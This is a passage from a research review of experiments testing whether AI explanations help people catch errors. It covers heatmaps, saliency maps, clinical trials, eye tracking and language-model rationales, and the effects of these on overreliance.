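The timings don't quite fit that account. People took almost 13 seconds longer per photograph with shifted boxes than with correct ones, which suggests that they noticed the problem and counted more carefully. An overseer with hundreds of cases to review might not have that time. Small dots at the centre of each creature worked better than boxes and halved the average error to 0.7. When the researchers shifted the dots by the same distance, people took only 18.5 seconds per photograph. A dot has no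 outline to compare with the edges of the fish, so a small shift is harder to notice.

### The map or the prediction

People may hardly use a saliency map if they can judge an AI's output directly. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* by asking 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models for recognizing animals. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the breeds a model had predicted and saliency maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

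One model worked normally and four had faults. Three of the faulty models had been trained on wrongly labelled photographs, had lost some of what they had learned, or had to classify breeds that were not in their training data. The testers rejected these three. They said this was mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the maps.

The fourth faulty model had learned to rely on the background instead of the dog. Most testers said that the map failed to highlight what they expected, but they were less decisive about this model. Its median rating was 2 with two types of map and 3 with the third, and some people still recommended it. The normal model also had a median rating of 3 with that third type. So the testers used the maps, but treated odd highlighting as weaker grounds for rejection than a wrong breed. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people know something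 about dogs. In a field where the testers couldn't recognize a wrong answer, they might have depended more on the maps.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to say whether an AI had labelled individual photographs correctly. Everyone saw the AI's label and its confidence. Some also saw either one of three types of heatmap or three similar photographs from the AI's training data. Two types of heatmap showed what had influenced the AI. The third came from separate software that marks the most eye-catching object in any picture, so it contained no information about the AI's reasoning.

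| Shown with the label and confidence | Varied objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap from a second method | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the AI | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The figures are the share of labels that people judged correctly. The AI was wrong about two-thirds of the photographs in the pool, partly because the researchers had subtly altered some of them to fool it. For varied objects, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the three heatmaps, so seeing what this particular AI had used had no detectable benefit. For dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either the second heatmap or the similar photographs than with the confidence score alone.

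Heatmaps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest to match how often each kind occurs. People then judged 84.8% of the labels for varied objects correctly with only the confidence score, and roughly 87–89% with a heatmap. But the heatmap unrelated to the AI also helped, so people may have used the highlighting just to find the main object in the picture.

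The study also compared people's accuracy with standard localization scores, which measure how well a heatmap matches a hand-drawn box around the object. The two were poorly correlated, so a developer could not count on the heatmap with the best localization score to be the one that helped people most.

Ordinary saliency maps could be too noisy to be a fair test. To address this objection, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, drew their own ideal maps. They recruited 43 people with experience of machine learning. In one task, participants chose which of two models was more likely to recognize correctly whether a picture contained a bus or train. One of the models had been trained on photographs of cars by mistake. The ideal maps followed simple rules that participants weren't told, and the difference between the two models'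 maps always indicated the right choice.

People with no maps chose correctly 67.8% of the time, compared with 75.6% for those who had the ideal maps throughout. In a second task, they predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's answer, with 56.9% accuracy without maps and 68.1% with the ideal ones. Neither gain was statistically significant, but each group had only about six people, so the study could easily have missed a useful improvement.

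Participants' written responses are more informative about how they used the maps. Five of the 12 people with ideal maps mentioned that one model mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with one of the six without maps. In the blurring task, the maps seem to have distracted people from a simple pattern in the outputs. When a model had found no bus or train in the original picture, blurring did not change its answer. Five of the six people without maps noticed this, compared with four of the 12 with ideal maps and even fewer with ordinary maps. One person who saw ordinary maps decided instead that the model looked for "streaks of similar colour".

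Having the maps on screen also changed how people worked. Seven of 18 people said they compared new pictures with similar earlier ones when they had seen maps only during practice, but only one of 18 said so when the maps stayed on screen for the test. So people did use the maps, but they relied less on evidence from the models' past answers.

### Conditions under which location helps

Müller's review covers 68 studies of how saliency maps for images affect people's performance, including the experiments by Chu, Ray, Adebayo and Nguyen and their colleagues. In 47 of the studies, researchers compared people with and without maps. Maps improved performance in at least one comparison in 26 of these studies, made no difference in 33 and worsened it in 14. Some studies reported more than one of these results. These counts don't measure the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies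 reported a statistical analysis.

Whether maps helped depended most on the task. They helped more often when people had to understand the AI than when they had to classify the picture. They helped most consistently when people were looking for bugs and biases, such as a model's reliance on the background. That task is closer to approving a system than to accepting or rejecting one output.

In tasks about the AI, maps were usually more helpful when the AI was wrong, because they could reveal that it had used the wrong part of the picture. In tasks about the picture, they helped only when the AI was right, so a person reviewing single cases tends to benefit from the map when there is no error to catch. A map can even make errors harder to catch. Müller describes a 2023 experiment by Maehigashi and colleagues in which well-placed highlighting led people to agree with the AI whether it was right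 or wrong. People would do this if they took relevant highlighting as a sign of a correct answer, which is the rule that Ray and colleagues observed.

Even for understanding the AI, maps help only if the location of the evidence explains the output. Müller cites three experiments by Colin and colleagues (2022) in which people had to predict the AI's answer. Maps helped when the AI had a bias and when it distinguished two similar kinds of leaf by a particular part of the leaf. They didn't help when it confused two similar species of fox. The maps for the foxes looked almost the same whether the AI was right or wrong, so people learned where it had looked but not what it had mistaken for what.

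The quality of the maps had surprisingly little effect in most of the studies that varied it. But Müller left out simulated explanations and plots of data, so this conclusion doesn't cover tasks like the one with artificial curves. In a separate 2024 experiment on visual quality control, Müller and colleagues used simulated highlighting. People had to find faults, so they needed to know where to look. They performed worse with misplaced highlights than with none, and misplaced highlights did more harm than any other AI error in the experiment.

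A 2019 chess study by Puri and colleagues had a similar result. One type of map helped experienced players choose moves, while two others made them play worse by highlighting too few or too many positions. People who were shown maps as feedback while learning to distinguish similar categories were also more accurate in a later test. In both cases, people could see the important detail once they knew where it was, but had trouble finding it alone.

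When showing the location isn't enough, Müller recommends adding information about what the AI recognized there, for example with other pictures it treats as similar. In every study that compared such a combination with an ordinary map, the combination helped people more. Müller notes, though, that researchers often design these comparisons to show off a new method.

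## Experiments with clinicians and records of where they look

Clinicians know where on an X-ray the signs of a disease should be, so they ought to notice when a heatmap marks the wrong place. In its guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers of medical AI to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

### A trial with deliberately biased predictions

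Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested that hope with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

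Each clinician judged two patients without AI and then six with an AI's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

One biased model in the trial predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's article *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers trained this model to estimate age from X-rays and presented its output to clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia. In one example, the heatmap marks the collarbones, chest bones and spine, because bone density is a sign of age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

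Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with AI.

| Source of the predictions | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of accuracy, which was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so heatmaps may have undone a good part of the harm or none of it. Clinicians who saw them were still clearly less accurate than they had been without AI.

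### Whether clinicians missed, misread or discounted the location

A clinician who realized that the AI was relying on bones could have ignored it and diagnosed the patient unaided. If everyone had done so, accuracy would have returned to about 73%. The trial can't show why this didn't happen, because it recorded diagnoses but not what clinicians saw or thought.

Some clinicians may not have looked at the heatmap long enough to notice where the colour fell. Others may have misunderstood it. Jabbour told the university that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". Someone who thinks the colour shows where the disease is, instead of what influenced the prediction, may see colour on the spine and assume the heatmap is just imprecise. The ribs also cross the lungs on a chest X-ray, so highlighting on them can seem to mark lung tissue.

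Clinicians may also have noticed the odd location and given it little weight, as some lay people did when a map marked the wall behind a face. This would be somewhat reasonable, because a highlighted collarbone is evidence that the AI reasoned badly, but an 85-year-old with a fever and a cough may still have pneumonia. Clinicians who set the AI aside because of the odd location would have gone back to their own judgement, but the loss of 9.1 points shows that many were still following the prediction.

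The trial compared heatmaps with no heatmaps, so it measures how well heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model, not how much clinicians rely on which area is highlighted. Measuring that reliance would require showing two groups of clinicians the same patient and prediction, with the lungs highlighted for one group and the bones for the other.

### Written explanations compared with heatmaps

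A rationale can describe what the AI found as well as where. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared rationales with heatmaps in a study of 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each person judged 80 X-rays in four sets of 20. In one set they saw only the AI's suggestion, such as "pneumonia". In the others they also saw a heatmap, a rationale or both. Participants thought a different AI made the suggestions in each set, but the same model made them all, and 70% were right.

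The model had learned to write rationales from real radiology reports, so its rationales described a finding's location, size, severity and certainty. Because it wrote each rationale to go with its own prediction, a wrong prediction could come with a fluent description of the evidence for it.

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four sets. But when the AI was wrong, participants with rationales were 6.2 points less accurate than those with heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Overall, they also agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other sets.

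Three expert radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically true, which is separate from its faithfulness. Whether an explanation helped depended heavily on this rating.

| | Explanation mostly false | Explanation mostly true |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | Helps people notice the error | Makes the error convincing |
| AI right | Makes people doubt a good suggestion | Supports a good suggestion |

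When the explanation was as good or as bad as the suggestion, people who saw both a heatmap and a rationale were 6.3 points more accurate than people who saw no explanation. When the quality of the explanation and the suggestion didn't match, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Participants seem to have treated a correct explanation as a sign of a correct suggestion, much as Ray and colleagues' participants did with relevant highlighting. With rationales alone, they were less sensitive to the explanation's quality and tended to agree with the AI even when the rationale was poor, which helped them if the AI was right. When a wrong suggestion came with a mostly correct rationale, they were about 10 points more likely to agree with the suggestion than if they had seen no explanation.

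Participants' preferences would have been a bad guide to safety. On average, they ranked rationales first and heatmaps last, below getting no explanation. They also believed the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with rationales.

Kayser and colleagues suggest that assertive or human-like language may have encouraged overreliance. But a rationale differs from a heatmap in many ways, so the study can't show whether people relied on the stated location, the severity or the confident tone. One way to find out would be to change "left lung" to "right lung" in an otherwise identical sentence.

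### Physicians' ratings of different formats

In a smaller survey for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 28 physicians and five medical students rated a diagnosis with no explanation and eight explanation formats: heatmaps, bounding boxes drawn around the suspected disease, written reports, chatbot conversations and four combinations of these. The table gives average ratings out of 5 for the single formats and the best combination.

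| | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Bounding box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Chatbot | 3.67 | 2.76 | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| Bounding box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

Heatmaps and boxes both show a location, but participants found boxes much easier to understand. A box has a definite edge and looks like a mark a colleague might make, whereas a heatmap leaves the reader to decide how much colour matters.

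Participants also saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each format, and trusted about half of the incorrect ones. They made the most false diagnoses with heatmaps. Even with a box and a report, 32% of their diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

This seems to contradict Kayser and colleagues, whose participants resisted wrong suggestions better with heatmaps than with text. Kayser and colleagues' study deserves more weight on this point because Wagner and Schlippe used only one incorrect diagnosis per format, so a single difficult X-ray could have made a format look dangerous. Wagner and Schlippe's materials still illustrate an advantage of text. In one example, the AI diagnosed atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but the report beneath the diagnosis described a small pneumothorax, which is air around the lung, and otherwise clear lungs. A physician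 who read the report could see that it didn't support the diagnosis.

### Dermatologists who saw a named sign and its location

Explanations appeared more useful in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 magnified photographs, eight of each. The AI's explanation named a recognized sign of melanoma or of a harmless mole and outlined where it appeared. The screen showed only the AI's highest-confidence explanation.

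The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles they got right, was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations. The difference was statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half an extra photograph classified correctly per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. How much they improved was unrelated to their experience.

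All participants first saw the AI's diagnoses without explanations. At least two weeks later, they judged the same photographs in the same order with explanations. Chanda and colleagues cite radiology studies to argue that doctors rarely remember medical images. That makes it less likely that participants recalled particular photographs, but they could still have been more practised or more careful the second time. A group that saw the diagnoses without explanations both times would have shown how much of the gain came from repetition.

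Part of the gain could also come from the dermatologists agreeing with the AI more often. In the cases with usable eye-tracking data, their agreement with it rose from 85.5% to 87.4%. The AI had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on its own test images, so following it slightly more often would tend to help even dermatologists who were no better at spotting its mistakes.

An earlier experiment by the same group found a smaller, statistically non-significant gain. It showed people every sign the AI had predicted, including low-confidence ones, and the researchers suspect that the longer list confused them. If so, the choice of signs may matter as well as their position on the screen.

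### Factory workers and radiologists

The best evidence for heatmaps comes from two experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects, with a picture of a faultless board for comparison. In the second, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw an AI's score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen group in each experiment also saw a heatmap.

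| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI outputs accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps improved balanced accuracy in both experiments without slowing people down. They helped the factory workers in every respect. A worker who sees one component highlighted can compare it in a few seconds with the same component on the faultless board. Non-experts recruited online improved by 6.3 points on the same task, so the benefit did not depend on knowing the products.

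The radiologists also improved with heatmaps, but by raising fewer false alarms rather than finding more lesions. From the figures in the table, they wrongly saw lesions in about 14 of the 43 healthy X-rays with the score alone and about 10 with heatmaps. They also accepted more of the AI's mistakes, so overreliance rose from 42.3% to 49.2%.

Both results about wrong outputs rest on very few images. The AI's accuracy implies that it was wrong about five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. The two groups of radiologists therefore differed by about a third of an image per person, and a different set of five mistakes might have reversed the result. The gain from accepting correct outputs is more reliable because it comes from the other 45 X-rays.

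### What eye tracking adds

These accuracy figures don't measure whether people looked at an explanation. Chanda and colleagues recorded the dermatologists' gaze and counted fixations, the brief moments when the eyes rest on one spot. In the sessions with explanations, dermatologists averaged 22.7 fixations when they disagreed with the AI and 16.7 when they agreed. The gap was similar without explanations. Disagreeing may have made them look more closely, or a confusing lesion may have caused both the disagreement and the extra looking. When the AI was wrong, adding explanations did not significantly change the number of fixations.

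Intensive-care doctors looked more at dangerous advice than at safe advice, but they did not look more at the explanations for it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) fitted 19 doctors with eye-tracking glasses in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient. The doctors chose doses of two drugs for sepsis, then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI, along with four explanations. One explanation ranked the five most important features, and another showed influential cases from the AI's training.

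The screen with the AI's advice drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance.

The doctors could often recognize unsafe advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports decisions from all 38 doctors, half of whom had usable gaze data. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Those with gaze data did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor any more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The unsafe doses were extreme, so a doctor could reject them from the number alone. More doctors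 might have looked at the explanations if the errors had been less obvious.

An explanation can also lead people to recheck the evidence. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), 56 medical students and doctors judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI was wrong about six of them. Half the participants could open a card that named a region to check and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung.

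| When the AI was wrong | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze shifts between the AI's answer and the X-ray | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Seconds spent looking at the X-ray | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The card clearly changed where people looked, but it changed decisions only slightly, by about a third of an X-ray per person. Han and colleagues do not treat this small change as evidence of better diagnosis. They also caution that a shift in gaze can reflect uncertainty and does not prove that someone has checked anything.

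### Why looking is not reliance

Gaze data can't show whether changing part of an explanation would change a decision. In the simulated ward, how long doctors looked at the AI's advice and explanations had no clear relationship to how far they moved their doses towards the advice. The number of fixations on an explanation also didn't match how useful doctors said it was. Of the four explanations, doctors looked most at the training cases, relative to their size on the screen, but rated them the least useful.

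Eye tracking is more informative when people do not look at an explanation, because one they never saw could not have influenced them. To study reliance on localization, researchers could move the highlighting at random and record both gaze and diagnosis. If people looked at the misplaced colour and made the same decision, they either gave it little weight or did not understand it. Asking them afterwards what the colour meant could distinguish these two possibilities. Researchers could have used the same approach to find out why clinicians followed Jabbour and colleagues' biased models.

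### The wider clinical evidence

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. It does not cite the experiments by Jabbour, Kayser, Chanda or Senoner and their colleagues described here, so it is largely separate evidence. The median study had 10 clinicians, and the reviewers judged only eight studies to have a low risk of bias.

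Of the 34 studies that directly measured diagnostic decisions, 23 reported a positive effect. But some of these compared clinicians who had both an AI prediction and an explanation with clinicians who had neither, so their results don't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

In a study by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heatmap. The review counts this as a positive result, but the improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed because of the heatmap, 31% changed for the worse.

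Other careful studies in the review also found little benefit from showing a location. Carlile and colleagues (2020) deployed an AI with heatmaps in an emergency department, where 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses in response. In a study of 28 clinicians by Rezaeian and colleagues (2025), diagnoses were less accurate when maps of a breast tumour's location were added than with a simpler display. The review also discusses an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), but excludes it from the main analysis because people had drawn the explanations by hand. In that experiment, which covered 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, heatmaps did not reduce overreliance on wrong suggestions about mammograms.

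Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from an AI's mistakes. Two found that they did, two found that they made matters worse, and two had mixed or null results. Both successful designs went beyond highlighting. One gave clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar cases. These two studies had only 10 and 16 participants, so their results are promising but not conclusive.

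### Why the results differ

The table shows how much accuracy changed when researchers added an explanation to the same AI's predictions. The figures for dermatologists, factory workers and radiologists are changes in balanced accuracy, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Participants | Explanation | Who was compared | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | Heatmap | Random groups | +7.7 |
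| Radiologists | Heatmap | Random groups | +4.7 |
| Dermatologists | Named sign and outline | Same people, explanation second | +2.8 |
| Hospital clinicians, biased AI | Heatmap | Random groups | +2.3, not significant |
| Hospital clinicians, standard AI | Heatmap | Random groups | +1.5 |
| Neurosurgeons | Heatmap | Same people, explanation last | +0.8, not significant |

The task probably explains much of the difference in results. A missing component or a lung lesion is in one place, and someone who looks there can often tell whether the AI is right. The cause of respiratory failure is harder to check this way, because heart failure and pneumonia can affect the same part of the lung, and the answer also depends on symptoms and blood tests. The neurosurgeons had to classify tumours, and knowing where a tumour is doesn't show what type it is. The dermatologists' explanations named the sign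 as well as outlining it, which addressed this problem.

Senoner and colleagues suggest another reason why heatmaps added only 1.5 points with the standard model in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues. The clinicians in that trial also saw heatmaps from deliberately biased models, which may have reduced their trust in the AI generally. But clinicians who trusted the AI less should also have followed the biased predictions less, and there was little sign of that.

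Whether heatmaps help also depends on how often the AI is wrong. They made Senoner and colleagues' radiologists accept more of the AI's outputs, both correct and incorrect, which helps when most outputs are correct. If the radiologists accepted and overruled outputs at the same rates with a less accurate AI, the heatmaps would help less.

| AI outputs that are right | Correct decisions, score only | Correct decisions, with heatmap |
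|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70.9% | 79.0% |
| 70% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 50% | 65.1% | 66.5% |

The gain shrinks from eight points to less than two, even though everyone uses the heatmap as before. Real radiologists would probably become warier of an AI that was wrong half the time. Still, an experiment with a mostly accurate AI can show a large benefit from heatmaps that don't help people catch its mistakes. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, half of the AI's predictions came from biased models, so extra agreement with the AI was much less likely to look like an improvement.

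## Experiments on written rationales from language models

Kayser and colleagues' experiment could not show which property of a rationale persuaded doctors to accept a wrong X-ray reading. Other experiments vary the rationale's text.

Suppose a language model advises the loan officer to approve an application because "income covers the repayments, though existing debt is high". A researcher could change several parts of this rationale without changing the advice.

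| Part | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Length | Add three sentences about the applicant's job |
| Expressed confidence | Begin with "I am not sure, but" |
| Internal consistency | Add an income figure that is lower than the repayments |
| Sources | Link to the applicant's payslips |
| Arguments for and against | Leave out the clause about debt |
| Links between steps | Present the debt as the reason for checking income |

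Some of these changes also affect which features the rationale includes, or whether those features count for or against the decision. For example, leaving out the clause about debt removes a feature and the only evidence against approval. It is also hard to change one part alone, because adding a source or a counterargument makes the text longer.

### Explanations, contradictions and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants thought aloud and could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked, but could not search the web. They ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of 34 cases when it was right and 9 of 13 when it was wrong, and they were just as confident when it was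 wrong.

Participants said their reliance on ChatGPT was affected by how much supporting detail they saw, whether the details contradicted each other, and whether there were sources. One person noticed that ChatGPT had dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006, asked three more rounds of questions, and reached the right answer. Across the study, participants got the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

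The researchers then tested these features on 308 American adults. Each person answered eight two-choice questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

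| Participants who agreed with Theta | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

An explanation without sources raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by almost 5. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. When they saw neither, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, probably because people tend to get these questions wrong.

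Whether people do better with sources alone or with sources and an explanation depends on how often the AI is right. Theta, the AI in the study by Kim and colleagues, was right half the time, and people were correct 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 51.5% with both. If people kept accepting answers at the same rates, showing both would be better for any AI that was right more than about 57% of the time. Kim and colleagues note that real systems are much more accurate than Theta.

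Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source, 24.2% if they had seen sources without opening any, and 19.5% if there were none. Careful people may be more likely to click, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of those a language model supplies. Participants checked sources much more often in the think-aloud study (63.8% of cases) than in the experiment (25.8%), which supports Buçinca and colleagues' suspicion that thinking aloud makes people more careful.

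Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with these explanations, compared with 83.3% with consistent explanations and about 73% with no explanation. A contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect.

It isn't clear that readers were reacting to the inconsistency itself, because each contradiction revealed the correct answer. For example, Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million. A reader could divide the two numbers and see that the answer was wrong. The three questions may also have been easier in other ways, since the researchers did not plant the contradictions. No correct answer came with a contradictory explanation,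 so it is unknown how often a contradiction would lead people to reject good advice.

### Length and expressed confidence

People may also judge an answer by how long the text is or how confident it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. Participants saw the question and the model's text, but not the model's internal probability for its answer.

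The researchers compared the models' internal probabilities with people's confidence using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The three models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, but the confidence of people who read the models' usual explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. These people also tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

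In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations in three lengths and three levels of confidence. The shortest contained only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", the short ones typically had 24 to 34 words, and the long ones 64 to 115. The researchers balanced the versions across questions, so the questions were unlikely to explain a difference between lengths.

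People's confidence rose sharply as the wording went from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure", and it also rose with the length of the explanation. Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, though. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. Both scores were low partly because the researchers had assigned the wording regardless of the model's internal confidence, so "I am sure" accompanied both right and wrong answers.

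The researchers then looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, participants' estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at recognizing right answers. Relying on confidence wording can therefore be useful if the wording reflects a reasonably accurate probability. The matched wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. An overseer in that position could still reject the output or refer the case to someone else.

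In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about length. They asked 24 professionals, from fields such as finance and healthcare, whether a language model had answered 15 critical-thinking questions correctly. Eight answers were right. In the other seven, the researchers left the reasoning intact but put an error in the conclusion. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant judged the answer correctly.

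| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 71.5% | 81.1% | 79.5% |
| Model wrong | 24.5% | 54.2% | 30.7% |

The results are weak evidence about the effect of length, although medium-length answers look much safer. Friedman and colleagues sorted the finished answers into thirds by word count instead of writing each answer in three lengths, so each length covered different questions, with only two or three wrong answers per length on average. The estimates are also very uncertain, and the true figure for wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 71% at medium length and from 17% to 49% for long answers.

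The labels also mean different things in the two studies. The median answer in Friedman and colleagues' study had 70 words, which would have counted as long for one of the models in the earlier study. Steyvers and colleagues' finding that extra text raises confidence is more reliable, because they compared different lengths for the same questions. It is still unclear whether there is also an ideal length for catching errors.

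Friedman and colleagues' results may be more informative about contradictions. Every wrong answer in their study had a conclusion that didn't follow from the reasoning above it, and participants missed nearly half of these errors even at medium length. Some noticed, and one wrote that "there is a switch at the end". Others trusted the reasoning and deferred to the conclusion without checking that the two agreed. As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, a contradiction on the screen often didn't lead people to reject the answer.

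A designer can also mark uncertainty within the text instead of stating it once. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some people saw uncertainty marked on tokens, which are words or parts of words. This increased their agreement with the AI but did not help them detect errors. Others saw uncertainty marked on larger units called relations. They clicked on fewer links and made fewer web searches, but did not agree with the AI more often. Readers may rely on such marks instead of checking, which is safe only if the marks cover most of the errors.

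### Arguments for and against an answer

A rationale usually supports the answer it accompanies. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether adding the case against the answer helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, who knew some science but would struggle to solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, four right and four wrong. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct judgement.

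The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One showed only the answer. Another added the model's full reasoning trace (the text it produced while working out the answer), and a third showed a summary of that trace. The last two included an explanation written afterwards by a separate model, one defending the answer and the other arguing both for and against it.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
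|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw two-sided explanations, and they still accepted more right answers than with no explanation. One-sided explanations led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones, much as the explanations did in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

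The paper concludes that reasoning traces also increase false trust, but its own figures don't support this. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

By this measure, false trust was highest when people saw only the answer, at 47.3%. It was 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided explanations. People with traces accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, but they accepted considerably more right answers, so traces seem to have helped overall.

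The advantage of two-sided explanations is also uncertain. Each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements, so a gap of seven points between two displays could easily be due to chance. One of the small clinical studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed also found a benefit from two-sided arguments, which adds some support.

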